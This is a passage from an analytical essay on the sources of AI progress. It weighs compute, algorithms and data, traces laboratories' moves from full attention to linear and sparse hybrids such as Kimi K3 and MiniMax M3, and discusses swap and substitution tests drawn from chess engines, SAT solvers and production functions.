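Both comparisons also pick extreme cases. The models with the best scores tend to have very large budgets, and the cheapest adequate models tend to come from the most efficient developers.

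Some of the efficiency of small models may also come from large ones. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and distilling the original into the smaller one. The 10^21.4 FLOP figure includes only the small model's own training, so it is a poor guide to how much compute a laboratory would need to reach a level that no model has reached before.

### How firm the 80 to 90% is

The compute figures for the top models are the weakest part of the study. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4.5, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4 and the rest of the fit stayed the same, the contribution from compute would fall from +2.9 to +2.2. Compute would still be by far the largest contributor, and GPT-4.5 would look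 less inefficient.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from that outside source. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the top model, with compute contributing +1.5 and shared progress +0.7. But they list V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP you get by counting only the parameters it uses for each token. Counting all 671 billion parameters gives roughly the higher figure.

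With the lower figure and the rest of the fit unchanged, compute would contribute only about +0.5, less than shared progress. The higher figure would also make DeepSeek look less efficient than it is, which may be why its estimated advantage over small developers is only 2.3-fold. Compute probably explains most of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, but the improvement from Llama 2 to V3 seems to have depended much more on methods. The 80 to 90% figure describes a few very expensive models and does not apply to AI progress in general.

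The estimate of shared progress is also uncertain. Almost all of the 7.5-fold gain appears between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the second, which ended in June 2024. The third period shows no further gain. Methods are unlikely to have stopped improving in mid-2024, so this pattern may have more to do with which models entered the sample. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at major developers, the period effects were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also tested whether the benefit of extra compute had grown over time. The estimates suggested that it had, but were too imprecise to be conclusive.

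The study's main results rest on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro. On a test of hard mathematics problems, compute still accounted for about three-quarters of the top models' performance, but shared progress rose to 11-fold and the spread within companies to 186-fold. METR's time horizon measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli cites an estimate that better software produced 46% of the growth in this time horizon, and uses a range from 31% to 71%. Judging AI by the work it can do may therefore give methods far more credit than judging it by exam scores.

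The sample also ends in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models, which use extra compute on each answer. Mertens and colleagues excluded them because they had no data on that extra compute. When they added ten such models, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. The study therefore provides little evidence about progress since then, much of which came from training models to reason and to work as agents.

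### What made GPT-2 600 times cheaper

Individual researchers can afford to train small models repeatedly, which allows a more detailed accounting. OpenAI's original GPT-2 took a week to train in 2019 and cost about $43,000. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, announced that his open project nanochat had beaten GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after three hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73 (reproduced in Willison 2026). The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. A week later, nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* recorded a faster run of 2.76 hours.

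In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests how the factors might divide:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Optimizations | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

"Learning algorithms" here includes architecture and optimizers. "Optimizations" are changes such as FlashAttention, which make a particular set-up run faster on specific chips. The four factors multiply to 600, but all are rough guesses, and only the hardware figure is based on a measured trend, 30% annual growth in computing speed per dollar. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model and presents the list as a check on whether his general account is plausible.

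Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), made a similar calculation for Karpathy's earlier replication, which cost $672 in 2024. Gundlach attributes about a 10-fold cost reduction to cheaper hardware and a 3-fold reduction to fewer operations, which leaves about 2.25-fold for better use of the chips. This is close to Byrnes's 2.5, but Gundlach warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four.

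The hardware figures differ more, since Gundlach finds a larger gain over five years than Byrnes does over seven. Gundlach compared the peak speeds and rental prices of two chips, while Byrnes used an average trend. If hardware contributed 10-fold to the 600-fold gain, everything else contributed 60-fold rather than 100-fold.

Data is even harder to separate from method. Gundlach assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times over, whereas replications usually go through a larger collection once. Some of the apparent gain from better data may therefore come from knowing how much text to use and how often to repeat it. Gundlach estimates that, with the amount of data fixed, better quality yields only a 2-fold to 4-fold gain. Patel and Han found that data contributed more than the recipe, but they too judged models by benchmarks, and training on educational text may raise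 scores simply because the text resembles the questions.

The 600-fold figure also can't show what drove progress at the frontier, because it holds performance fixed at GPT-2's level, where nobody needs a larger budget and gains that depend on scale are small.

### Counting the same gain twice

Byrnes wrote his essay partly to dispute an estimate by Dario Amodei, who guessed in 2025 that better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware were producing about a fourfold gain each year. Over seven years, that rate would give a 16,000-fold gain. Amodei was describing the rate at the time, and earlier rates may have been lower, but Byrnes thinks even a few thousand-fold is far too much. He suspects that the estimate counts some hardware growth as gains from algorithms and efficiency.

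His main example concerns utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Suppose a laboratory runs at 60% utilization and then buys more chips. Connecting them causes delays that cut utilization to 40%. The laboratory's engineers rewrite the code and bring utilization back to 60%. They can fairly say they made training 1.5 times as fast.

Now suppose the laboratory had doubled its chips and utilization was 60% both before and after. It would do exactly twice as much useful computation. Without the engineers' work, utilization would have fallen to 40%, and the doubled chips would have done only 1.33 times as much as before. The gain therefore divides into 1.33 for the chips and 1.5 for the engineering. Multiplying the full doubling by 1.5 would count the engineering twice and give a threefold improvement. Alternatively, the whole gain can be credited to the chips,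 assuming that good engineering comes with them.

Published figures suggest that much engineering work goes into keeping utilization from falling as systems grow. A commenter on the essay listed utilization of 30% for an Nvidia system in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024. The 2019 figure was for a single chip, while the Llama run used 16,000. Byrnes argues that such work can't keep multiplying efficiency year after year, because utilization can't exceed 100%.

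His other example is a new chip that can calculate with lower-precision numbers. Engineers adapt the training method so that the model loses little accuracy, and together the chip and their work cut the cost 1.3-fold. An outsider who compares chips by peak speed per dollar has already counted this saving as hardware progress, so adding it to the total for algorithms would count it twice.

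## What happened when laboratories tried to replace attention

The hybrid that Merrill and colleagues tested had about 7 billion parameters. Since early 2025, several companies have replaced most of the attention layers in far larger models and sold them. MiniMax did so, then returned to full attention for its next model. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, built a hybrid with 2.8 trillion parameters.

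Both companies wanted to reduce the cost of processing long texts. An AI agent working on software may read and write hundreds of thousands of tokens in one job, and full attention compares each new token with every earlier one. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, the head of pretraining for MiniMax's M2 model, calls the search for efficient attention "a race to save compute". Sun adds that a team seeking better quality from the same amount of text would probably work on something else.

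### How linear attention corrects its memory

Schlag and colleagues showed that without softmax, a layer can add every key-value pair to one matrix, S, and retrieve values by multiplying S by a query. But this fails when a stored value changes. If a program sets a variable to 5 and later to 7, and the layer writes both values under the same key, a lookup returns 12 instead of 7.

The delta rule avoids this by checking the memory before each write. The layer uses the new key k to retrieve what S already holds, compares that with the new value v, and writes only the difference:

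S_new = S + β · (v − S k) kᵀ

Keys have length one, and β sets how much of the correction the layer makes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). With β = 1, the layer reads the old value, 5, and adds 2, so later lookups return 7.

The layer's recall is inexact when keys resemble each other. For example, suppose it stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and then 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Before the second write, a lookup with the second key returns 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the layer writes a correction of −1. The second key now returns exactly 2, but the first returns 4.4 instead of 5. Without the correction, the first key would return 6.2 and the second 5, both further from the stored values. Full attention would keep both pairs intact.

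Newer versions also let old content fade to make room for new content. A layer runs several copies of this operation, called heads, in parallel. Gated DeltaNet, used in Alibaba's Qwen models, has one fading rate per head. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) has many per head, so a head can discard one kind of information quickly and keep another.

Each correction depends on the memory left by the previous token, as in an LSTM, but the formula only multiplies the memory and adds to it, so engineers can combine many updates. They split the text into chunks, calculate all the corrections within a chunk as large matrix multiplications, and pass the memory from one chunk to the next. With chunks of 64 tokens, for example, a text of 32,768 tokens takes 512 sequential steps instead of 32,768.

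Each head's memory in Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An ordinary attention head with keys and values of 128 numbers each would store that many numbers after 64 tokens, and about 16,000 times as many at the million tokens K3 can read.

### Why hybrids keep some full attention

A head with 128-dimensional keys can keep at most 128 of them fully separate, and an agent searching a large program may need to tell thousands of names apart. In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a fixed memory of 64 numbers to retrieve exact items from a text. It failed 99.4% of the time, but the errors disappeared when they added one layer of full attention.

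They point out that this comparison does not hold resources equal, because the added layer has its own memory, which grows. They also prove that any fixed-size memory must fail on a long enough text, because it can hold only a limited number of bits.

That proof has little bearing on the lengths people use today. If all 96 heads on K3's model card have such a matrix in each of its 69 linear layers, those layers hold about 109 million numbers. A perfect code would need far fewer numbers to record a million tokens. In practice, linear attention stores tokens much less efficiently than a perfect code would, so similar keys interfere long before the space runs out.

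In a hybrid, the linear layers keep a running summary and the full attention layers look up exact details. If one layer in four keeps full attention, the storage that grows with input length is 75% smaller than in a full-attention model. It still grows, so a hybrid processing four million tokens needs as much storage as a full-attention model processing one million.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

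MiniMax released a hybrid model, Text-01, in January 2025 and built a reasoning model, M1, from it that June. M1 had 456 billion parameters. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), seven of every eight layers used Lightning Attention, a type of linear attention, and the eighth used softmax attention.

MiniMax chose this design partly because of tests of billion-parameter models. One alternative was a hybrid whose less compute-intensive layers used ordinary attention over a sliding window of recent text. According to *MiniMax-01* (2025), the team wanted to compare designs at equal speed, so it left out windows longer than 1,024 tokens, which trained more slowly than Lightning Attention.

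The next model, M2, used full attention in all 62 layers. Sun's post and a later report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026), give three kinds of reason for this choice.

The first problem was evaluation. On the standard benchmarks of the time, including MMLU and a long-document test, the hybrids had seemed as good as full attention. At larger scale they were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining facts from several places, though Sun gives no figures. The team designed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But nobody knew whether those tests would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that no test covered. Zhao and colleagues' softmax experiment, in which benchmark accuracy fell sharply while loss barely rose, suggests that this worry was reasonable. Harder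 tasks also take far more compute to measure reliably.

Software was another obstacle. In theory, linear attention becomes cheaper than full attention at a few thousand tokens. In practice, Sun writes, many linear designs spend their time waiting for data even during training, and three standard ways of serving models cheaply did not yet work well with them:

- **Low-precision storage.** Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding, and it keeps updating the same numbers, so errors can build up.
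- **Prefix caching.** When a new request begins with the same text as an old one, full attention can reuse the stored keys and values up to any point. A linear layer has overwritten its earlier memory, so the software must have saved a copy at the right place.
- **Speculative decoding.** A cheap method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. If the model rejects a draft, full attention simply deletes the extra entries, but a linear layer has to restore an older memory.

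Sun thought all three were solvable. Kimi later had to solve at least the second.

The third reason was quality on long texts, and here MiniMax did publish numbers. They come from sliding-window hybrids that the team tried for M2, not from the earlier hybrids with linear attention:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
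| The same task in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into a rare language from reference material in the context | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| Fixing real software bugs, after further training | 54.7 | 50.2 |

The first two rows show why the problem did not appear in short tests. The hybrid did better than full attention on a few tasks, including one where an agent serves retail customers (67.5 against 62.3), but it did much worse on long texts.

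These results are weaker evidence about hybrids than they seem, because the team began with full attention and then continued training with sliding windows, for up to trillions of tokens. Sun writes that the heads that find and copy earlier text form at the start of training, and that later training can hardly change them. A model trained as a hybrid from the start might develop those heads in the layers that keep full attention. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Google's Gemma models limit attention in many of their layers to a window, and Sun recommends studying both.

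MiniMax changed course again in 2026 with M3, which uses sparse attention. The layer keeps every past key and value, but a quick filter picks the blocks of text that look relevant, and the layer applies attention only to those. MiniMax reports that at a million tokens, M3 uses a twentieth of the compute per token that the previous generation did, processes input more than 9 times as fast and generates output more than 15 times as fast.

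Sparse attention doesn't compress the past, so it can still recall details exactly if the filter picks the right block. MiniMax says sparse attention matched full attention on the vast majority of capabilities it tested. The company had thought much the same about its first hybrid, but this time it has published a model that it says beats GPT-5.5 on a difficult programming benchmark.

### Kimi's hybrid at 2.8 trillion parameters

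In October 2025, Zhang, Lin and colleagues at Moonshot reported the opposite result in *Kimi Linear*. They trained a hybrid of KDA and full attention with 48 billion parameters, using 3 billion for each token. The hybrid beat a full-attention model trained with the same recipe on every task they evaluated. It needed up to 75% less memory for past tokens and generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

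Three differences could explain why Kimi Linear did better than MiniMax's hybrid. KDA corrects what is stored in its memory, while Lightning Attention only adds to its memory and lets old content fade. Recent hybrids like Kimi's also keep full attention in about a quarter of their layers, twice the share in M1. The better result could also come from the tests, since Kimi Linear was much smaller than the model in which MiniMax had noticed a problem. Separating these explanations would take large training runs that changed one thing at a time.

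Kimi K3, released in July 2026, showed at least that such a hybrid could work at scale. Kimi lists 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active for each token, and 93 layers. Of those layers, 69 use KDA in place of full attention and 24 keep full attention. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, K3 scored 74.7, compared with 73.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Models from different companies differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of attention. But if the linear layers weaken such reasoning, the effect was too small to keep K3 from leading on this test.

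Kimi (2026) reports that K3 still trails those two models in overall performance but turns compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. That gain reflects a sparser mixture-of-experts design, better training and data recipes, and Attention Residuals, which lets each layer vary how much it draws on the layers before it, as well as the replacement of attention. Even if architecture had produced the whole gain, it would equal about seven months of growth in training compute at the recent rate of fivefold a year.

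Linear layers should matter most for the price of long texts, and Kimi has since moved further away from full attention. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes how K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps the 69 linear layers but replaces full attention with sparse attention in the other 24. For each query, the sparse layers select up to 2,048 earlier positions to read, or about one in 500 in a million-token text. The two companies started from opposite conclusions about linear attention, but both now sell models in which no layer reads the whole text at every step.

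### Who else has switched

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-Next in September 2025. It combines Gated DeltaNet and full attention in a three-to-one ratio, according to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. The team kept this approach and published a report on the design of a successor, Qwen3.8-Next, in August 2026. GLM-5.3-Flash, from another Chinese developer, uses Kimi's KDA.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Yandex's Alice AI Team, 2026), the most informative report, describes a Russian model with 80 billion parameters, 36 KDA layers and 12 full attention layers. In trials on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. This independently supports Kimi's choice of linear layer, but it does not show that linear layers are better than full attention.

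Yandex also measured how much architecture mattered compared with everything else. Its team trained four models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each. The first used the Qwen3-Next architecture with Yandex's older data and settings. The team then changed the data, the architecture and the training settings in turn, keeping each earlier change:

| Configuration | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
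| Qwen3-Next architecture, older data and settings | 63.0 | |
| New data | 67.0 | 3.9 |
| New data and architecture | 68.6 | 1.7 |
| New data, architecture and settings | 69.1 | 0.5 |

Data produced 64% of the improvement, architecture 27% and settings 8%. Making the changes in a different order could have given different shares, and the settings may have mattered more than their 8% share, because the new architecture had to run with the old settings at first. Both architectures are hybrids, so the 27% is the gain from replacing one successor to the transformer with another, and it leaves out any gain from the first switch from transformer to hybrid. The share for data is close to the two-thirds that Patel and Han found with much smaller models.

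The hybrids differ in how much full attention they keep:

| Model | Released | Linear layers | Other attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | 7 in 8 | 1 in 8, full |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 3 in 4 | 1 in 4, full |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 of 93 | 24, full |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 69 of 93 | 24, sparse |
| AliceAI-Foundation | November 2026 | 36 of 48 | 12, full |

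Olmo Hybrid also keeps full attention in every fourth layer. Four teams use nearly the same ratio, but this is weaker evidence that the ratio is right than four independent results would be. The teams read one another's papers, and copying a ratio that works takes much less effort than searching for a better one.

All of these companies publish their designs, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the architectures of their leading models. These three may have made the same switch, found something better, or decided that full attention is worth the extra compute and memory. Open-weight developers may also have more reason to economise, since many of them have fewer chips and compete on price. So the public record shows that hybrids can come close to the frontier, but not which architectures the frontier models use.

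### Do successors win on merit or because they suit the chips?

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. On this view, attention's success is partly luck, because graphics processors built for video games happened to be good at the large matrix multiplications that attention uses.

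In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur explained how such luck can become permanent. In his model, people choose one after another between two technologies, and each choice makes that technology more attractive to the next person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all laboratories value design A at 10 and design B at 8, and the other half the reverse. Each adoption adds 0.1 to a design's value by producing better code and more experience. If A happens to get more than 20 adoptions ahead, its advantage exceeds 2, and every later laboratory chooses A, including those that would have preferred B. This happens even if B would have improved faster than A with the same number of adopters.

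Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, described this loop to Chris Potts in *Podcast episode: Sasha Rush* (2022). Because the transformer works now, he said, "it will be built into the hardware, then it will become more dominant". He added that companies training very large models have to plan years ahead, so they are unlikely to risk a major change even if a better design exists.

The switch to hybrids shows that this lock-in was real but not permanent. The old design had benefited from years of work on FlashAttention, while the new ones needed their own code. Kimi had to write fast code for KDA, called FlashKDA, and new software to spread its experts evenly across chips. It also contributed a version of prefix caching that works with KDA to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Alibaba's Gated DeltaNet needed its own code too, and *FlashQLA* (2026) describes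 a way to divide one long text among several chips.

Arthur's mechanism now also helps the newcomers. Kimi published its code, so the next company to try KDA can start from that code. Yandex took about six months to develop its entire model, including choosing KDA.

AI is also making it easier to switch architectures. Kimi says an early version of K3 did most of the team's low-level code optimization late in the project. MiniMax had M3 speed up a matrix multiplication program on Nvidia chips, a job the company says takes an experienced team one to two weeks. In about 24 hours, M3 raised the program from 7.6% to 71.3% of the chip's peak speed. If models can do this for unfamiliar operations too, a new architecture will no longer need years of accumulated code before it can compete.

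Laboratories can't change the chips, so every design that has succeeded so far was shaped to fit them. KDA uses a restricted version of a more general formula because the restriction greatly reduces computation. M3's sparse attention reads each block of memory once and in order, since scattered reads are slow. MiniMax's early trials excluded long windows, also for speed. A design that had to process tokens one at a time would never get a trial at this scale, even if it were better per operation.

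Training comparisons can partly separate a design's own merit from its fit with the hardware. If a new design does better after training on the same text with the same recipe, it has an advantage apart from speed. If it wins only when both designs get the same number of chip-hours, its fit with the hardware may explain the result. By Kimi's account, Kimi Linear did better with the same text and recipe, and Olmo Hybrid reached the transformer's loss with fewer tokens, so hybrids seem to have real merit as well as a good fit. They also won even though the existing code favoured full attention. But these comparisons cover only designs that run well on GPUs, not ones that would need a different kind of chip.

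The record mildly supports Alexander's prediction of an orderly succession. Companies found a workable replacement for most attention layers while transformers were still improving, and Kimi went from 48 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion in about nine months. But those nine months followed years of public research on linear attention, and MiniMax abandoned its first attempt.

### Does a hybrid count as a replacement?

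Rush has a bet on this with Jonathan Frankle, whom he described in 2022 as a Harvard professor. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold forecasting market about the bet, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds the state of the art on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on January 1, 2027.

Rush took the other side because of S4, an early state-space model that, like linear attention, reads text through a fixed-size memory. He also wanted to be optimistic about science, and hoped that someone in a laboratory with a small budget could find something radically new. He had concluded that nothing important in the transformer's core structure had changed in its first five years, and he told Potts that he expected to lose.

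Forecasters have mostly agreed with Frankle. Traders on Manifold, who use play money, put his chances at 64% at one point. On Metaculus (2024), another forecasting site, 19 forecasters gave transformers a 98% chance on a very similar question. Neither number means much unless the reader knows what the forecasters would count as a transformer.

Kimi K3 shows how hard that is to decide. Compared with the design of 2017, most of its main parts have changed:

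| Part | Transformer of 2017 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing information between positions | Softmax attention in every attention layer | KDA in 69 layers, softmax attention in 24 |
| Representing word order | A signal added for each position | No separate signal; the KDA layers supply it |
| Combining layers | Each layer adds its output to a running total | Each layer weighs the outputs of earlier ones |
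| Feed-forward layers | One network for every token | 16 of 896 experts for each token, plus two shared ones |

Two features of the transformer remain. Layers that move information between positions still alternate with layers that process each position separately, and the model can still train on a whole text in parallel. These are probably the transformer's most important features, but they would also describe many designs that nobody in 2017 would have called transformers.

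Other forecasting questions use different definitions of a transformer. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts any model in which attention layers do most of the mixing between tokens, and explicitly includes linear attention, so K3 would qualify. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* requires multi-head self-attention at the model's core but allows certain modifications. K3 uses multi-head self-attention in only about a quarter of its layers, so the answer could depend on how strictly the judge interprets "core".

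The broader definition could make the bet almost impossible for Rush to win. Chen, Chen and colleagues cite a mathematical result that puts state-space models and linear attention in the same family. If every form of linear attention is Transformer-like, the kind of model that inspired Rush to bet against the transformer might count as one too. According to the creator of the Manifold market, Rush already defines transformers broadly enough to include mixture-of-experts models, as long as the experts are transformers.

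K3's architecture may not decide the bet, which is about the best models, because K3 trailed two closed models when it came out. As of early December 2026, the bet has less than four weeks left, and Frankle and Rush may have to settle it without knowing how the leading models work.

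## Tests that could show which factor dominates

The outcome of the bet between Frankle and Rush will show which kind of model is ahead, but not why. To learn what sets the pace of progress, researchers have to change one factor while holding the others constant, or find a case where this nearly happened.

### Old methods on new machines

A swap test runs an old method on new hardware and a new method on old hardware. If hardware matters most, the old method should perform nearly as well as the new one when run on new hardware. If ideas or engineering matter most, the new method should do well even on old hardware.

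In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt a network for reading handwritten digits that LeCun and colleagues had published in 1989. It had 9,760 parameters and trained on 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster. The extra speed did not improve accuracy, because the same program with the same data only finishes sooner. The original network misread 102 of 2,007 test digits and the copy misread 82. Karpathy could not reproduce the result exactly because the original images are lost, so he used similar ones.

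He then kept the images and the size of the network but added techniques from the following 33 years. A different loss function and optimizer cut the errors to 72. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel cut them to 43, and dropout with a simpler activation function cut them to 32. These changes needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989. Karpathy also tried both methods on a larger set of images:

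| Errors on 2,007 test digits | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 method | 82 | 54 |
| Modern method | 32 | 24 |

Better methods helped more than extra data, whichever was added first. But the 1989 method also trained for more passes on the larger set and processed about 30 times as many examples in total, so the improvement from 82 to 54 reflects both more data and more compute.

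None of the helpful changes replaced the convolutional design. Karpathy tried a tiny transformer of about the same size, and it did worse. He also points out that several later inventions, such as normalization layers, matter mainly in much larger networks. Adding them to a 1989-sized network therefore shows no benefit, even if modern systems couldn't work without them.

Chess programs allow a longer comparison because they all have Elo ratings. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) repeatedly halved the computation per move of Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, and measured the loss in rating to estimate how well it would play on older computers. By this estimate, on a 1997 home computer it would have matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue that year. Home computers running the software of their own time reached that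 level only around 2006.

The value of extra compute depended heavily on how much Stockfish already had. Halving the compute lowered Stockfish's rating by only 14 points at about 17 million positions per move, but by 335 points at about 8,500.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tested the opposite swap by comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the new one. A good home processor had become only eight times as fast over that period, and this speedup closed between 30% and 50% of the rating gap, depending on the rating list used.

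Hippke later tested a much older program, Rebel 6. It had a rating of 2415 on a 90-megahertz computer from 1994, and modern hardware raised that to about 2689. Stockfish 13 scored 3630 on similar modern hardware, so the faster machine closed only 23% of the gap. Stockfish could match Rebel's rating on the modern machine by examining 20,000 positions per move, compared with Rebel's 16 million. At the speed Hippke lists for Stockfish 8 on a 1995 Pentium, examining 20,000 positions takes about three seconds.

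These results seem to favour software, but Stockfish 13 judges positions with a small neural network trained on modern computers, so part of the apparent software gain depends on newer hardware. Christiano had anticipated this problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, where he offered a prize for a version of the experiment that excluded any knowledge that had taken more compute to produce than the old programmers had available.

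Christiano also wanted to separate software that is better on any machine from software that is better only on a big one. Suppose a new program can beat an old one using 1% of the old hardware, while the old program would need 10,000 times the new hardware to compete. The new program is then 100 times as efficient at the old scale. The other factor of 100 is a scale-dependent gain, which comes from adapting to bigger computers.

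Christiano later looked at Hippke's results and found that whether hardware or software mattered more depended on the target level of play. Modern software would have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of that compute more than a thousandfold. Hardware therefore mattered more for reaching the 1995 level, but software mattered more for reaching the 2015 level, because the old programs could hardly reach it with any amount of compute.

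The experiment on SAT solvers that Ho and colleagues cite covers all four combinations. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, gave each solver 15 minutes per problem and counted how many of 200 problems it solved. These are the averages for three old solvers and three new ones:

| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
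| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

New hardware alone increased the number of problems solved by 27, new software alone by 41, and the two together by 138. About half of the combined improvement appeared only when the solvers had both, so it can't be attributed to hardware or software alone.

The gains also varied widely between solvers. Grasp, the oldest, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, while siege, another old solver, went from 37 to 93. The winner of a 2019 competition solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where the other two modern solvers did better. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware. Fichte and colleagues also limited every solver to 512 megabytes of memory, which probably understates what the new computer could do. Researchers had long used these problems to tune solvers,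 which may favour the new ones.

### The experiment missing for language models

Nobody has published a swap test of this kind for large language models. Gundlach and colleagues compared architectures in small runs but did not vary the training data. Patel and Han varied data and recipe together, but used only transformers. Epoch AI's newsletter calls for experiments at larger compute scales that also measure gains from better data and from post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on text.

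A full version would vary architecture, data, recipe and compute together. It could compare four architectures (an LSTM, the 2017 transformer, a modern transformer and a hybrid), each with three corpora and three recipes from different years, for a total of 36 combinations. Each combination would be trained three times at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP to show how much results vary by chance. All the runs together would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

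Every architecture would also need the same number of tuning trials at each size. Melis and colleagues needed about 1,500 trials to tune one LSTM properly. The experiment could use 1,500 trials for each combination at the smallest size and 50 at each of the next two sizes. This would add about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, bringing the total to about 0.3% of the compute used to train Grok 4. A frontier laboratory could easily pay for that, but a university probably couldn't.

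If architectures are replaceable, the well-tuned designs should stay within a small, constant factor of one another at every compute level. If the lack of one idea can stall progress, some designs should fall further behind as compute grows, regardless of data and recipe. The LSTM would be the most informative case, since Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated curves to project a 352-fold disadvantage for it at a budget close to 10²² FLOP.

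If the engineering view is right, data, recipe and tuning together matter more than architecture. To test this, the experimenters should report the best result after 10, 100 and 1,000 trials at the smallest size. If a carelessly tuned modern transformer performs worse than a carefully tuned older one, much of the progress people credit to architecture may come from engineering practice.

The hardware view is harder to test this way, because the experiment's designers choose how widely to vary compute. An experiment that varies compute 10,000-fold will make it look more important than one that varies it a hundredfold. The range should therefore match how much compute budgets grew over the period being studied.

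Giving each design the same number of tuning trials can still favour transformers. Engineers have spent years learning which settings suit them, and fifty trials achieve more from a good starting point. Modern corpora may favour transformers too, because developers chose the texts by training small transformers on candidates. An LSTM would also take much longer than a transformer to use 10²² FLOP, since it has to read each text in order. The experimenters should therefore compare the designs at equal chip-hours as well as at equal FLOP.

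### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

A swap test looks at finished methods. Substitution tests look at how laboratories produce new ones, and ask whether more research labour can replace the compute that researchers use for experiments. Economists describe this with a production function:

Y = [α·K^ρ + (1−α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and α sets how much weight compute gets. The important parameter is ρ, which determines how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is near 1, a laboratory short of chips can get almost the same output by hiring more people. When it is strongly negative, output depends almost entirely on whichever input is scarcer. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is above 1 when the inputs replace each other easily and below 1 when they are mostly complements.

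Suppose K and L both start at 1 and have equal weight, and the laboratory adds labour but no compute:

| ρ | σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 | 464 |
| 0 (the limiting case) | 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| −5 | 0.17 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

At ρ = −5, ten times the research labour raises output by only 15%, and even an unlimited amount would add no more. Increasing both inputs tenfold raises output tenfold in every row.

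If hardware economics is the main limit, ρ should be strongly negative. Byrnes emphasizes toy models, so he should expect compute to matter very little. If engineering practice is the main limit, good work should also make up for a large shortage of chips. But L includes both inventing architectures and tuning them, so even a precise estimate of ρ couldn't show which kind of work matters more.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for its research. In that case

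ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company should use σ% more compute per researcher.

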